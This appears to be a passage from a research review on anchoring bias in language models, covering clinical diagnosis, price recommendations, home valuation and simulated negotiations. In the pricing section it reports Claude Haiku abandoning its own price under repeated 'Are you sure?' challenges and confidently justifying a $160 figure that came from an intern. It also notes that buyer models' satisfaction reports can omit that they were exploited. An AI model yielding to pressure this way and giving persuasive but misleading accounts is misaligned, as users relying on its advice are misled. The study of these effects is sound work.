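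A preference for the middle levels can make sense in a real emergency department, where few patients are at level 1. But all the models scored above 0.5 when they read the records, so they must have used the other levels more then. Something about the conversations seems to push them toward the middle.

Srirag and colleagues also measured surprisal, the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct level. A model that spread its probability evenly over the five levels would have a surprisal of ln 5, or 1.61. On the generated conversations, the average surprisal of the four open-weight models started above that and rose at every checkpoint. For Gemma-4-31B it rose from 8.45 to 10.27, which corresponds to a drop in probability from about 1 in 4,700 to 1 in 29,000.

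Srirag and colleagues interpret the rise in surprisal as a sign that new evidence moved the models away from the right answer. But Gemma-4-31B had the highest surprisal and also the highest kappa, which hardly changed over the conversation. Average surprisal is an average of logarithms, which a few very confident mistakes can dominate, so the model may have become surer of the same wrong levels. Anchoring could explain that, but so could a general tendency to become more confident as the text gets longer.

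The models may also handle dialogue badly. One prompt tested this indirectly with an instruction to extract the vital signs, symptoms and medical history before applying the triage rules. It lowered every model's score on whole generated conversations, which suggests that the models weren't merely overlooking facts. But the prompt also included an instruction to choose the most urgent level that fits, which could have caused errors of its own. In a cleaner test, a clinician would write a record from the finished conversation and give the model only that record. If the scores returned to between 0.6 and 0.7, the dialogue format would be the problem.

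All six models scored higher on the clinician-written conversations, which suggests that the generated text partly caused the lower scores on the generated conversations. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.629, the same as on the records. The comparison is loose because the patients are different and 50 conversations give wide margins of error. Later turns brought no reliable improvement in the clinician-written conversations either.

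### Wrong first diagnoses that persist

In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 20 difficult blood cancer cases. Each case had three rounds: an outpatient visit, a hospital work-up and a final stage with genetic results. In each round, the models chose what information to request, one item at a time, and gave a diagnosis and a treatment plan. Their earlier answers stayed in the prompt.

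Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly correct, 212 were still not fully correct in the third round. Braitsch and colleagues call this pronounced anchoring, but the correct answer also became more demanding between rounds. In one case, the first answer was acute leukaemia with a recurrent blood clot in the lung, and the later one also required the leukaemia's relapse and genetic class, and heart failure. A model could replace a wrong disease with the right one and still be counted as failing to recover because it left out the subtype. Completely wrong diagnoses fell from 107 to 73. Of the 307 diagnoses that were correct in the first round, 156 were no longer fully correct in the third, which a wrong first impression can't explain.

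Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its faulty first diagnoses and Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight, while Gemini 3.1 Pro corrected none of nine. Missing evidence may account for many of the failures, since a model that never requests the genetic results has little reason to change its diagnosis, even if it isn't anchored to it. On average, models obtained 57 percent of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26 percent in the third.

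The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.6 review 1,008 pieces of written reasoning from 17 models, including itself, for signs of particular biases. It found 93 errors in 89 of the pieces, so it labeled fewer than 9 percent of them as showing anchoring. The three most common labels were anchoring, premature closure and search satisficing, and the last two both mean stopping too soon. An author checked 50 of the reviews.

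Claude Sonnet 4.6 received one such label in the case of a 70-year-old man with a new lump on his ankle. The model took two of his medicines as a sign of HIV and stuck with a diagnosis of Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer associated with HIV. The man was actually taking them to prevent infections after a transplant, and his lymphoma had returned.

This looks like anchoring, but a model without information about the medicines' other use would have written much the same thing. Nobody reran the case with a different opening to see whether the diagnosis changed. The reviewer's comments also refer to the correct diagnosis, and knowing the outcome makes an early mistake look more persistent.

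In another example labelled as anchoring, Qwen3 Next 80B kept its diagnosis of a transplant-related lymphoid disease in the second round. In its reasoning, the model gave the diagnosis's earlier grade of "partially correct" as one reason for keeping it. Keeping an answer that a grader has partly approved is sensible. Labels like these can suggest what to test, but they can't show that the first impression caused the error.

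### Evidence that changes a diagnosis

*From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) tested whether models would revise a wrong diagnosis if they received the right fact. The main experiment used 181 cases that the model could diagnose from complete information. (The model is GPT-5.5 in the main text but DeepSeek V3.2 in the appendix.) The model requested facts one at a time, and after each request a new prompt asked for a diagnosis from the facts collected so far.

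Of 630 wrong diagnoses, 572 were still wrong after the next request. In 300 of the 630 cases, the request had produced nothing new, so there was no reason to revise. In the other 330, a new fact arrived, and 58 of those diagnoses became correct.

Most of the facts the model requested were not very useful. Ling had the model rank the facts of each completed case by diagnostic value, without telling it the diagnosis. When given the three facts it had ranked highest, the model diagnosed 73.5 percent of cases correctly, compared with 33.1 percent after making three requests itself. In nearly two thirds of cases, it hadn't found the top-ranked fact after six requests.

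Ling then added facts to cases in which the diagnosis was wrong. The top-ranked fact corrected the diagnosis 38.8 percentage points more often than a control fact from the same case, and the third-ranked fact did so only 10.3 points more often. Ling found no clear difference between the top fact's effect after one request and after twelve, although it should have worked better after one if early diagnoses became harder to change over time. The comparison covers only 33 cases, and the prompts left out the earlier diagnoses, so it provides little evidence about whether a model would change an answer that was still in its prompt.

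Ling also found that average accuracy fell from 70.3 to 44.3 percent when the most useful facts came last instead of first. The average covers six stages of each case, and the model hadn't yet seen those facts in the early stages when they came last, so the drop isn't an order effect in the usual sense.

Early stopping can also look like anchoring. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, changing the order of the evidence changed 29.0 to 52.9 percent of final outcomes, depending on the model. But most models gave similar probabilities once they had read the same evidence, so the order mattered largely because it determined what a model had read when it stopped. When a model had stopped too early and given a wrong diagnosis, the researchers showed it enough evidence to settle the case. It then favoured the correct diagnosis in 49.2 to 78.4 percent of these cases.

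Models often stop gathering information early. In the psychiatric benchmark *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), they made most diagnoses before experts considered the information sufficient. Telling models that they could abstain made more of their diagnoses timely but also led them to miss many. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) includes cases in which GPT-5-mini answered at once when a laboratory result came early, while a later result left time for correction.

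### Two openings for the same patient

A better way to test the effect of a first impression is to begin the same patient's interview with different symptoms. Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) did this in *CLIMB* with simulated patients who each had two equally severe diseases. GPT-5.6 interviewed each patient twice, starting once from the symptoms of each disease. It found the disease behind the opening symptoms about twice as often as the other one, and its most common final answer was that disease alone.

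Because the patient is the same in both interviews, the opening must have caused the difference. But GPT-5.6 chose its own questions, so the opening also affected what it learned. It may have given the opening symptoms too much weight, or it may have weighed everything it learned fairly but never asked about the second disease. Kesmen and colleagues found some support for the explanation that it never asked. When the opening included two symptoms that both diseases share, GPT-5.6 found the second disease in 51 percent of cases instead of 37 percent.

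Asking more questions didn't solve the problem. When the researchers made GPT-5.6 continue to 20 questions, it found an average of 1.3 of the two diseases, and most of the diagnoses it added were wrong. Giving it the full record helped little. In the benchmark's main set of two-disease patients, it named exactly the right pair in 10 percent of cases with the record and 6 percent by interview. Much of its difficulty therefore doesn't depend on which symptoms come first. The researchers could isolate anchoring by keeping the questions and answers the same and changing only their order.

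### The model's own earlier answer

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested how models revise conclusions they have already stated. It used logic puzzles with invented words, so that no model could rely on medical or other knowledge. Each puzzle gives general rules that allow exceptions, and the model says whether a conclusion follows. The model then receives new facts one at a time and answers again after each.

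Nearly all of the nine models were more accurate when a new fact supported their previous answer than when it contradicted it. Several correctly identified a fact as weakening the conclusion but kept their previous answer, so the error was not simply a misreading of the fact. Sadhu and colleagues call this pattern confirmation bias, though it could also be anchoring on an earlier answer.

However, the two kinds of update aren't equally difficult. A model can be right after a supporting fact by repeating its earlier answer, but after a contradicting fact it has to apply an exception and change that answer. A model that isn't influenced by its earlier answer could therefore show the same gap if it is bad at applying exceptions. Sadhu and colleagues could check this by replaying the same facts with the model's earlier answers deleted, or with a "yes" changed to a "no". If accuracy on the contradicting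 facts rose when the earlier answers were deleted, those answers would be part of the cause.

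## Prices and valuations with a suggested figure

Unlike diagnoses, prices are numbers, so we can calculate an anchoring index for them. The largest experiment on suggested prices also compares suggestions that the model reads before it answers with suggestions that the user makes afterwards.

### A price for a T-shirt

In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, smaller models from Anthropic and OpenAI, recommend a launch price for a premium T-shirt. The shirt is made of Pima cotton, has a two-year guarantee and costs $12 to make, and the company wants a gross margin of at least 50 to 60 percent. The product brief also lists competitors' prices: $10 to $35 for fast fashion, $40 to $95 for premium basics (the brand's own category) and $100 to $180 for luxury basics. Without a suggested price, Haiku recommended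 $63.71 on average and GPT-5.4 Mini $56.97, each with a standard deviation of about $5.

In the other runs, the prompt had an extra sentence such as "An intern on the team suggested $52 to be the right price." The source was an intern, a colleague, the user's manager, a consulting firm, McKinsey, an unnamed "previous analysis" or another language model. The suggested price was the model's own median, about 20 or 55 percent above or below that median, or a fixed price of $10, $160 or $1,000. Each combination had 300 runs.

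Cohen and Hage-Youssef measured a mixture of anchoring, deference and reasonable use of advice. They call the effect confirmation bias, but they didn't test how the models seek or weigh evidence.

Averaged over the seven sources, a suggestion of $52 lowered Haiku's price by $5.38 and a suggestion of $78 raised it by $6.41:

anchoring index = (6.41 + 5.38) ÷ (78 − 52) = 11.79 ÷ 26 ≈ 0.45

That is close to the 0.46 of the Polish property professionals. GPT-5.4 Mini's index was 0.69, with suggested prices of $47 and $70. It usually answered near the suggested price. When the suggestion was $70, 85 percent of its answers were within $2 of it. Haiku was more likely to either copy the suggestion exactly or give a price further from it.

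Less plausible prices had much less influence relative to their distance, and it makes sense to discount them. With suggestions 55 percent above and below the median, the index was 0.14 for Haiku and 0.41 for GPT-5.4 Mini. With suggestions of $10 and $160, it was 0.04 for Haiku and 0.12 for GPT-5.4 Mini.

When an intern suggested $58, which was GPT-5.4 Mini's own median price, the model's average price rose to $63.04. This doesn't look like anchoring, because a pull toward $58 can't take the average past $58. Perhaps the model treated an intern's price as probably too low, but suggestions from other sources also raised the average, by $3.55 overall.

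This rise makes the model look more susceptible to high suggestions than it may be. Compared with runs that had no suggestion, a suggestion of $70 raised the model's price by $11.42, while $47 lowered it by only $4.51. Owusu and Feldman also found that high anchors influence language models more than low ones. But compared with runs in which someone suggested $58, the $70 suggestion raised the price by $7.87 and the $47 suggestion lowered it by $8.06. Most of the asymmetry at this distance therefore seems to come from mentioning any price. The anchoring index avoids this problem because a rise common to both conditions cancels out.

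### Who suggested the price

Haiku gave more weight to sources that sound more expert. When the suggestion was 20 percent away from Haiku's median, its index was 0.30 for the intern, 0.32 for another language model, 0.47 for the manager and 0.63 for McKinsey. The index was 0.58 for the unnamed analysis, although the prompt gave no information about who had done it or how.

Cohen and Hage-Youssef conclude that the source affected GPT-5.4 Mini's price mainly when the suggested price matched the model's own. The results at $70 fit this conclusion, since every source raised the model's price by about $11. But the source also made a difference at $47, where the intern's suggestion lowered the price by $0.66 and McKinsey's lowered it by $7.60. The resulting indices run from 0.52 for the intern to 0.81 for McKinsey, a range almost as wide as Haiku's.

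A consulting firm's price deserves more weight than an intern's, so these differences are partly reasonable. We can't tell whether 0.30 is too much for an intern, because the experiment didn't include a source with no knowledge of T-shirts. Attributing the same prices to a random-number generator, as Jhang did with factual questions, would show how much influence the number has on its own.

A suggestion can also make a model more likely to recommend the suggested price without changing its average recommendation. Haiku recommended exactly $65 in 33 percent of runs without a suggestion and in 68 percent when McKinsey had suggested $65, so its agreement is weaker evidence for that price than an independent second opinion would be.

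Anchors should have more effect when a model is less certain, and two less informative briefs partly test this. One replaced exact costs and margins with ranges, and the other left out the target margin and the cost of acquiring a customer. As expected, the index rose with both briefs, though only slightly, from 0.45 to 0.49 and 0.51 for Haiku and from 0.69 to 0.75 and 0.78 for GPT-5.4 Mini. However, when no figure was suggested, the models' answers varied about as much with these briefs as with the full one, so the missing detail may not have made the models much less certain.

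Cohen and Hage-Youssef also tried Gemini 3 Flash, which showed little or no sensitivity to the price or its source. They dropped it because its answers were somewhat unreliable and incoherent. That may be a good reason, but it means the detailed results cover only the two models that showed an effect.

### After "Are you sure?"

In the second part of the experiment, the model first recommended a price without a suggested figure. The user then asked "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" and gave a different price and its source. If the model didn't adopt that price, the user repeated it up to four more times.

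The table gives anchoring indices calculated from the average prices across all seven sources.

| Suggested prices | Haiku 4.5, suggestion in first prompt | Haiku 4.5, after one challenge | GPT-5.4 Mini, suggestion in first prompt | GPT-5.4 Mini, after one challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 20% below and above the median | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| About 55% below and above the median | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
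| $10 and $160 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

Haiku nearly always replaced its own price with a suggested one that was 20 percent away. In one run it first recommended $48 for a shirt. After the user mentioned that an intern had suggested $160, it recommended $160 and explained that the shirt belonged in the luxury category. It also gave a correct profit margin of 92.5 percent, so a reader who saw only the second answer would have little reason to suspect that the price came from an intern.

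The challenge moved Haiku substantially more than the same suggestion did beforehand, but it moved GPT-5.4 Mini's average less. Cohen and Hage-Youssef conclude that it moved both models substantially more because they rely on exact matches, which rose from 7 to 32 percent for a suggestion of $70. The share of answers within $2 of $70 fell from 85 to about 36 percent. Having already given a price seems to have made GPT-5.4 Mini less susceptible to the suggestion, while Haiku readily changed its first answer. Lopez and colleagues' advice to get a model's diagnosis before sharing one's own would help with either model here, provided the user keeps the first answer rather than asking the model to reconsider.

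Averages can mislead here too. When the suggested price was $100, most of Haiku's answers were either exactly $100 or within $2 of its original price, so an index of 0.80 mainly reflects how often it switched to $100.

### The number and the pressure

The follow-up message both expresses doubt and suggests a new price, so the experiment can't fully separate anchoring from giving in to pressure. Cohen and Hage-Youssef never had the user ask "Are you sure?" without a price. Their closest test was the suggestion of $1,000, which is useless as a price. Haiku's average and standard deviation stayed the same to the cent, so doubt alone doesn't seem to make it pick a new price. In the medical conversations, by contrast, vague doubt often made models change their diagnosis. But an absurd suggestion may also discredit the person making it, so the two cases aren't fully comparable.

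The repeated challenges give better evidence of pressure. They contain the same price from the same source, so an adviser who has already considered it learns nothing new about the shirt. Haiku adopted $160 in 12.6 percent of conversations after one challenge and in 83.4 percent by the end. Some increase would occur even without growing pressure, because each message is another chance to switch. With a 12.6 percent chance each time, the total after five messages would be

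1 − (1 − 0.126)⁵ ≈ 0.49, or 49 percent.

The actual figure is much higher, so repetition seems to have made Haiku more likely to adopt the suggested price. For GPT-5.4 Mini and a suggestion of $70, the same calculation predicts 86 percent, but the model adopted the price in only 68.1 percent of conversations, so there is no sign that repetition had the same effect on it.

Haiku resisted $10 much better than $160, and only 13 percent of conversations ended at $10. Cohen and Hage-Youssef call the two prices equally indefensible, but $160 is within the luxury range in the brief. A company could sell some shirts at $160 and make money, but it would lose money on every shirt at $10. So Haiku may yield more easily when it can find an argument for the new price.

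A better test would use three separate follow-ups. One would only express doubt, another would mention the suggested price without questioning the first answer, and a third would attribute that price to a random draw. Comparing the first two would show how much of Haiku's reversal comes from the doubt and how much from the suggested price. The third would show whether Haiku still changes its answer when the price has no credible source.

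### Watches, shares and earnings forecasts

The effects were weaker in *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* (2025). Five models each set the launch price of a new smartwatch 20 times after a low number and 20 times after a high one. The anchoring index was 0.13 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for GPT-4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 Beta and Sonar each gave the same price in all 40 runs. That fits the idea that anchors have less effect when a model already has a firm answer. But retail prices tend to cluster at figures such as $299, and always picking such a figure could hide a small shift. The study tested only one product, so we can't tell whether those three models would be as consistent with another.

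A 2024 study of financial judgments by Nguyen is now mainly of historical interest because the models it tested are obsolete. Stace Sirmans and colleagues ran a newer experiment on 48 models, which Schmitt (2026) describes in *Testing how AI makes investment-related decisions*. They gave each model the information needed to value a stock, and in one version added that it had traded at $50 a year earlier. The old price influenced the valuations, though less in newer models.

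Valuing a company usually involves a lot of guesswork, so last year's market price is some evidence, though weak, of what the stock is worth. Sirmans calls the old price irrelevant, which is right if the other information settles the stock's value.

Analysts' forecasts are also informative. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 13 models, most of them small, forecast companies' next quarterly earnings per share using the companies' official filings. In one set-up, the models saw the analysts' average forecast and made their own forecast. In another, they had to start from that average and choose an adjustment, keeping it close to zero unless the filing contained strong reasons for a change.

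Starting from the analysts' average raised the share of forecasts within the analysts' range from 41.1 to 59.5 percent, but it also increased the mean error against actual earnings by 10.8. The prompt limited adjustments to 3 in either direction, so the increase in error must come largely from cases in which the analysts' average was far from the result. The models beat the median analyst about as often as before, so a few extreme cases probably account for most of the increase.

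The models were following an instruction to stay near the average, and Wang and colleagues didn't vary that average, so this isn't a test of anchoring in the usual sense. No published experiment seems to have changed an analyst's target price and measured how far a language model's valuation moved in response.

### What a model receives when it values a home

No published experiment seems to have varied a home's asking price in a language model's prompt, either. Studies of models as appraisers do show what information the models use and how an asking price could reach them.

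The online appendix to *Generative AI and Price Discrimination in the Housing Market* (Tanlamai, Khern-am nuai and Cohen, 2026) reproduces the prompt given to GPT-4o. It lists a home's location, age, size and type, the quality of nearby schools, and risks such as flooding, but no asking price. It also includes an instruction not to use the internet. For an 88-year-old house in Livonia, Michigan, with three bedrooms and 926 square feet, GPT-4o answered $210,000.

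Even with this prompt, the asking price could have influenced the answer through training. The homes were on the market in August and September 2023, and GPT-4o's training data ran until October 2023. Tanlamai and colleagues repeated their analysis with GPT-3.5, whose data ended in 2021, and reached similar conclusions about price discrimination, but this doesn't show whether GPT-4o remembered any asking prices.

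In ordinary use, a homeowner or buyer can include the asking price in the question, or a model with web access can find it. The Paperless Agent's *How to Handle a Seller Who Priced Their Home with ChatGPT*, an article for estate agents, describes ChatGPT collecting figures from property sites such as Zillow and Redfin, including Zillow's automated estimate. Estate agents have an interest in casting doubt on such valuations, but a model could plausibly pick up the asking price this way. If the sites base their estimates partly on the asking price, that one figure could also look like several.

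Asking prices can also reach a model through comparable homes. *On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal* (Geerts, Reusens and colleagues, 2025) gave three models descriptions of homes in four markets, with or without a market report and up to ten priced examples. Ten examples, half of them nearby and half with similar features, worked best overall. In Barcelona, both the examples and the correct answers were asking prices, so a model that repeated local sellers' overly high prices would have scored well there, even if buyers later paid less.

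The table compares GPT-4o-mini, given ten examples, with LightGBM, a conventional statistical model trained on thousands of homes. Each also gave a price range meant to contain the true price 90 percent of the time.

| | King County, US | Flanders | Barcelona | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, average error | 18.6% | 31.7% | 18.4% | 41.3% |
| LightGBM, average error | 13.8% | 26.3% | 15.6% | 10.6% |
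| True prices within GPT-4o-mini's range | 35.5% | 25.8% | 40.3% | 1.2% |
| True prices within LightGBM's range | 90.5% | 90.5% | 86.2% | 85.1% |

These are old models, and newer ones do better on some tasks. In *MacroLens* (2026), language models given no examples were better than conventional methods at estimating rents but worse at estimating sale prices.

Geerts and colleagues didn't vary a suggested price, so their study can't measure how much a suggested price would change a valuation. The narrow ranges could still involve anchoring, because the model gave its range after its own estimate and may have stayed too close to it. Tversky and Kahneman explained people's overly narrow ranges in the same way. Asking for the range without first asking for an estimate would test this.

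The ranges also matter for how much weight an asking price should get. In King County, GPT-4o-mini's ranges were $98,319 wide on average. If its errors follow a normal distribution, that width implies a standard deviation of about $30,000, but the low share of true prices within the ranges implies one of about $107,000. An asking price whose error has a standard deviation of $60,000 should get a weight of 0.2 in the first case and 0.76 in the second. A model that relied on its stated ranges would give such a price far too little weight, and its low anchoring index would reflect overconfidence rather than good judgment.

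### Why an asking price is harder to judge than dice

Unlike the total of two dice, an asking price comes from a seller who knows things a short description may leave out, such as a new roof or damp in the cellar. That is a reason to move an estimate toward the asking price. But the seller also wants to be paid as much as possible, which is a reason to discount it.

Sellers can also sincerely misjudge what their homes are worth. BSI Economics, in *Should we always be afraid of putting a property up for sale*, cites research finding that homeowners overestimate the value of their homes by 8 percent on average, and notes that anchoring and a reluctance to sell at a loss can lead them to ask too much. If an owner overestimates by 8 percent and asks for that amount, a home listed at 360,000 is worth about 333,000. Other owners add room for haggling or ask for less to attract several bidders,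 so the same correction won't work for every asking price.

The right response also depends on what the user wants to know. Buyers may anchor on the asking price too, and pay more as a result. A model should allow for this when it predicts the sale price, but not when it estimates the home's value from similar homes.

Property has an advantage over sentencing because most homes eventually sell, so researchers can estimate how much weight asking prices should get. They could have a model value many homes without seeing the asking prices, then calculate which combination of its estimates and the asking prices best predicts the sale prices. The weight on the asking prices in that combination would be the justified weight for predicting sales. Researchers could then raise and lower the asking prices in new prompts to measure the model's anchoring index and compare it with the justified weight.

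The experiment should also include random numbers, because Węgrzyn and Kuta (2024) found in *The effect of anchoring bias on the estimation of asking and transaction prices* that these could shift people's price estimates by up to 10.5 percent of the asking price. It should use homes sold after the model's training ended, since the model could otherwise recall the sale price without using the asking price.

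## First offers in simulated negotiations

An opening offer is like an asking price, except that the other side can respond with a counteroffer. In simulated negotiations, one language model plays the seller and another plays the buyer. Each usually has a private reservation price, the worst price it will accept. If the seller won't go below 40 and the buyer won't go above 60, the bargaining range is 40 to 60, and any price inside it leaves both better off than no deal. The models take turns making offers, usually with a message attached, until one accepts, one walks away or they run out of turns.

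A higher opening price can raise the final price in several ways. The buyer may come to believe that the item is worth more or that the seller's costs are higher. The buyer may also concede more without changing either belief. Only the first two are changes in judgment, and they are anchoring only if they are larger than the information in the offer justifies.

### Splitting the difference

In an early and often cited experiment, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 bargain with itself in 100 games on NegotiationArena, a platform they introduced in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* The seller's cost was between 20 and 40, the buyer's limit was between 60 and 80, and the seller always made the first offer. The rank correlation between the first price and the accepted price was 0.716, where 1 would mean that ranking the games by either price gave the same order. Bianchi and colleagues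 took this as a sign that the first price is a strong anchor.

They also found that each new offer closely tracked the average of the previous two, one from each side. People often split the difference like this too. This habit alone makes the final price depend on the first offer, even if nobody's judgment changes.

Suppose the seller opens at 90, the buyer answers 30, and each later offer is exactly the average of the two before it. The offers are then 90, 30, 60, 45, 52.5, 48.75 and so on, and they close in on 50. To see why, call any two successive offers *a* and *b*. The next offer is (*a* + *b*) ÷ 2, so

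*b* + 2 × (*a* + *b*) ÷ 2 = *a* + 2*b*.

The earlier offer plus twice the later one therefore always gives the same total. When the offers have converged on a single price, that total is three times the price, which means that

final price = ⅓ × first offer + ⅔ × second offer.

If the seller opens at 120 instead of 90 and the buyer still answers 30, the final price rises from 50 to 60. The anchoring index is 10 ÷ 30, or about 0.33, although the buyer's view of the item and the seller may not have changed. A buyer who recognized the tactic could keep the price at 50 by answering 15 instead of 30.

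Slower concessions give the first offer more weight. If each side moves only a quarter of the way from its own last offer to the other side's, the weight is 3/7, or about 0.43, and it approaches 0.5 as the steps get smaller. An index below 0.5 can therefore come from a concession habit alone. The habit may still be bad, because it lets the other side gain by making an unreasonable offer.

Under this rule, the second offer counts for more than the first, so opening isn't necessarily an advantage. In another set of games, the seller's cost was 40 and the buyer's limit was 60. The seller always opened, but most pairs of models settled on a price below the midpoint of 50. As a buyer, GPT-4 paid 41 on average. As a seller, GPT-3.5 mistook its production cost for the price it was supposed to get in a fifth of its games.

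### Costs and failed deals

The correlation of 0.716 could also arise because the seller's cost varied from game to game. A seller with a higher cost has to open with a higher price and settle for a higher one. Suppose every seller opens at 30 above cost, and every deal ends halfway between the cost and a buyer's limit of 70. A seller with a cost of 20 then opens at 50 and gets 45, and one with a cost of 40 opens at 70 and gets 55. First and final prices are perfectly correlated, but neither seller would gain anything by opening higher.

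A high opening offer from a seller is some evidence that the seller's cost is high, and a buyer who expects that the seller can't lower the price much may reasonably offer more.

Failed deals can also create a correlation between opening offers and final prices. A seller who opens high may drive away buyers with low limits, which raises the average accepted price even if no buyer pays more than it otherwise would. A higher price in completed deals can also come with a lower average profit. If a seller with a cost of 40 gets 60 in 90 percent of negotiations after a moderate opening, the average profit is 0.9 × 20 = 18. If a high opening brings 66 but only 60 percent of negotiations succeed, the average profit is 0.6 × 26 = 15.6.

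One of Bianchi and colleagues' results does look like poor judgment. Buyers given a spending limit roughly ten times the seller's cost answered the seller's opening offer with a higher price in 41 percent of games, compared with 11 percent for ordinary buyers. The seller's offer can't have anchored these buyers, since they moved away from it. They may have anchored on their own limit, or tried to split the difference between that limit and the asking price. Telling them to be self-interested made no significant difference.

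### Changing the opening price

Keeping costs fixed and changing only the opening avoids the problem of costs. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) did this for a camera that the seller first offered at either $550 or $520. In a third version, the buyer made the first offer. The results first appeared in an earlier paper, *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025), and the buyers are old Gemini models.

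| Buyer | Average price, seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 | 0.18 |

We calculated the index from the average prices in the first two columns. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the index is what we would expect if each side closed a little over a quarter of the gap each time and the buyer's first counter-offer was the same regardless of the opening offer. For Gemini 1.0 Pro, it is so close to the ceiling of 0.5 that the buyer probably also made higher counter-offers after the higher opening. The averages have no margins of error, so the differences between models may not mean much.

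Oh and colleagues conclude that a buyer may gain by making the first offer. The two Pro models did, paying about $10 and $21 less than when the seller opened at $520, but Gemini 1.5 Flash paid about $10 more. A buyer that opens too high can end up paying more than if it had let the seller go first, so the value of going first depends on how much the buyer offers.

The seller's cost didn't change with the opening price, but the buyer couldn't know that, so it could reasonably treat an opening price of $550 as a sign of a higher cost than $520. Buyers do sometimes reason about costs. One Gemini 1.5 Pro buyer, given extra instructions on how to score a deal, noted the size of the seller's concession, guessed that the camera had cost the seller about $400, and worked out what a deal at $450 would be worth. Without those instructions, its written reasoning was mostly about tactics such as pretending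 not to be interested.

Models don't always stick to their own offers. A GPT-4o-mini buyer offered $480, lowered its offer to $475 and then $450, and finally agreed to $480. A seller can learn little from offers that shift like this, and the buyer's low offer loses any anchoring effect it might have had.

### Telling the seller to anchor

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, let the seller choose the opening price. They took 161 products from real online listings and gave each side a target price. In the first condition, neither side received advice. In the second, the prompt instructed the seller to open above its target. In the third, the seller received the same instruction and the buyer was told about it. Each condition had 322 negotiations, two for each product.

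The reported results are utilities, which measure how good the price is for one side. The table shows the averages converted back into prices, on a scale where 0 percent is the buyer's target and 100 percent is the seller's. In each row, the same model played both sides.

| Model | No advice | Seller told to open high | Buyer also informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 56% | 94% | 85% |
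| Llama 3 70B | 41% | 85% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 69% | 97% | 83% |

The instruction worked very well for sellers. GPT-4o's sellers got almost their full target price on average. Informing the buyer recovered only a small part of the buyer's loss. All differences within each row are statistically significant.

These are large effects, but the high opening may not account for all of them. In one pair of negotiations over an apartment, the seller's target was $2,550 and the buyer's was $1,530. Without the instruction, the seller opened at $2,550 and settled for $2,150. With it, the seller opened at $2,750 and settled for $2,450. The opening rose by $200 and the final price by $300. If the buyer's first reply had stayed the same, splitting the difference would have raised the price by only $100. The seller also came down by $300 instead of $400, so the instruction seems to have made it a tougher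 negotiator. To isolate the effect of the opening, the researchers could write the seller's first offer themselves and leave its instructions for the rest of the negotiation unchanged.

After each negotiation, both models answered 16 questions about their satisfaction with the result, the process, the relationship and their own conduct, on a scale from 1 to 7. Buyers paid much more when the seller had opened high, but they reported almost the same satisfaction. GPT-4o's average score for the process rose from 5.30 to 5.42. Takenami and colleagues examined 50 pairs of negotiations between GPT-4o models, and in 32 of them the buyer gave higher satisfaction scores after the high opening. They suggest that the buyer counts the seller's larger concession as a success.

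A model's questionnaire answers need not reflect any feeling, but they matter if somebody relies on the model's account of a deal. A buyer's report that the seller was fair and came down a long way would be accurate but would omit that the seller had started too high. Claude Haiku's confident case for a $160 T-shirt poses a similar problem.

Takenami and colleagues also replaced the buyer with a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept the same seller. The next table shows how much higher the price was than in negotiations without advice, as a percentage of the gap between the two targets.

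| Buyer | Rise when seller opens high | Rise when buyer is also informed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27 | 22 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 28 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 29 | 14 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 18 | 0 |

QwQ was built on Qwen2.5, so comparing those two is cleaner. QwQ lost less than Qwen2.5 to a high opening offer, and lost nothing on average when it knew about the tactic. OpenAI's o1 was as susceptible as GPT-4o until it knew about the tactic, but it still paid less than GPT-4o in every condition because it got a better price to begin with. Reasoning therefore made both buyers better negotiators.

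The researchers gave every model a random personality, described with adjectives that psychologists associate with traits such as agreeableness. None of the traits was reliably related to how much a high first offer cost the buyer, with correlations ranging from about −0.09 to 0.10. Studies of people disagree about whether such traits affect anchoring. The result with models shows only that a few adjectives in the prompt make little difference.

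### Quantities and payments

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a shop and its supplier negotiate both how many units the shop will buy and how much it will pay in total. Each unit costs the supplier $30 to make and sells for $60 in the shop. Only the shop knows whether demand will average about 80 units or about 40. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, each negotiated with a copy of itself. The shop made the first offer in 1,080 negotiations and the supplier did in another 1,080.

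The table shows the correlation between the opening terms and the final ones.

| | Quantity | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer opens, all negotiations | 0.911 | 0.862 |
| Buyer opens, high demand | 0.349 | 0.687 |
| Buyer opens, low demand | 0.310 | 0.628 |
| Seller opens, all negotiations | 0.164 | 0.381 |
| Seller opens, high demand | 0.435 | 0.725 |
| Seller opens, low demand | 0.269 | 0.478 |

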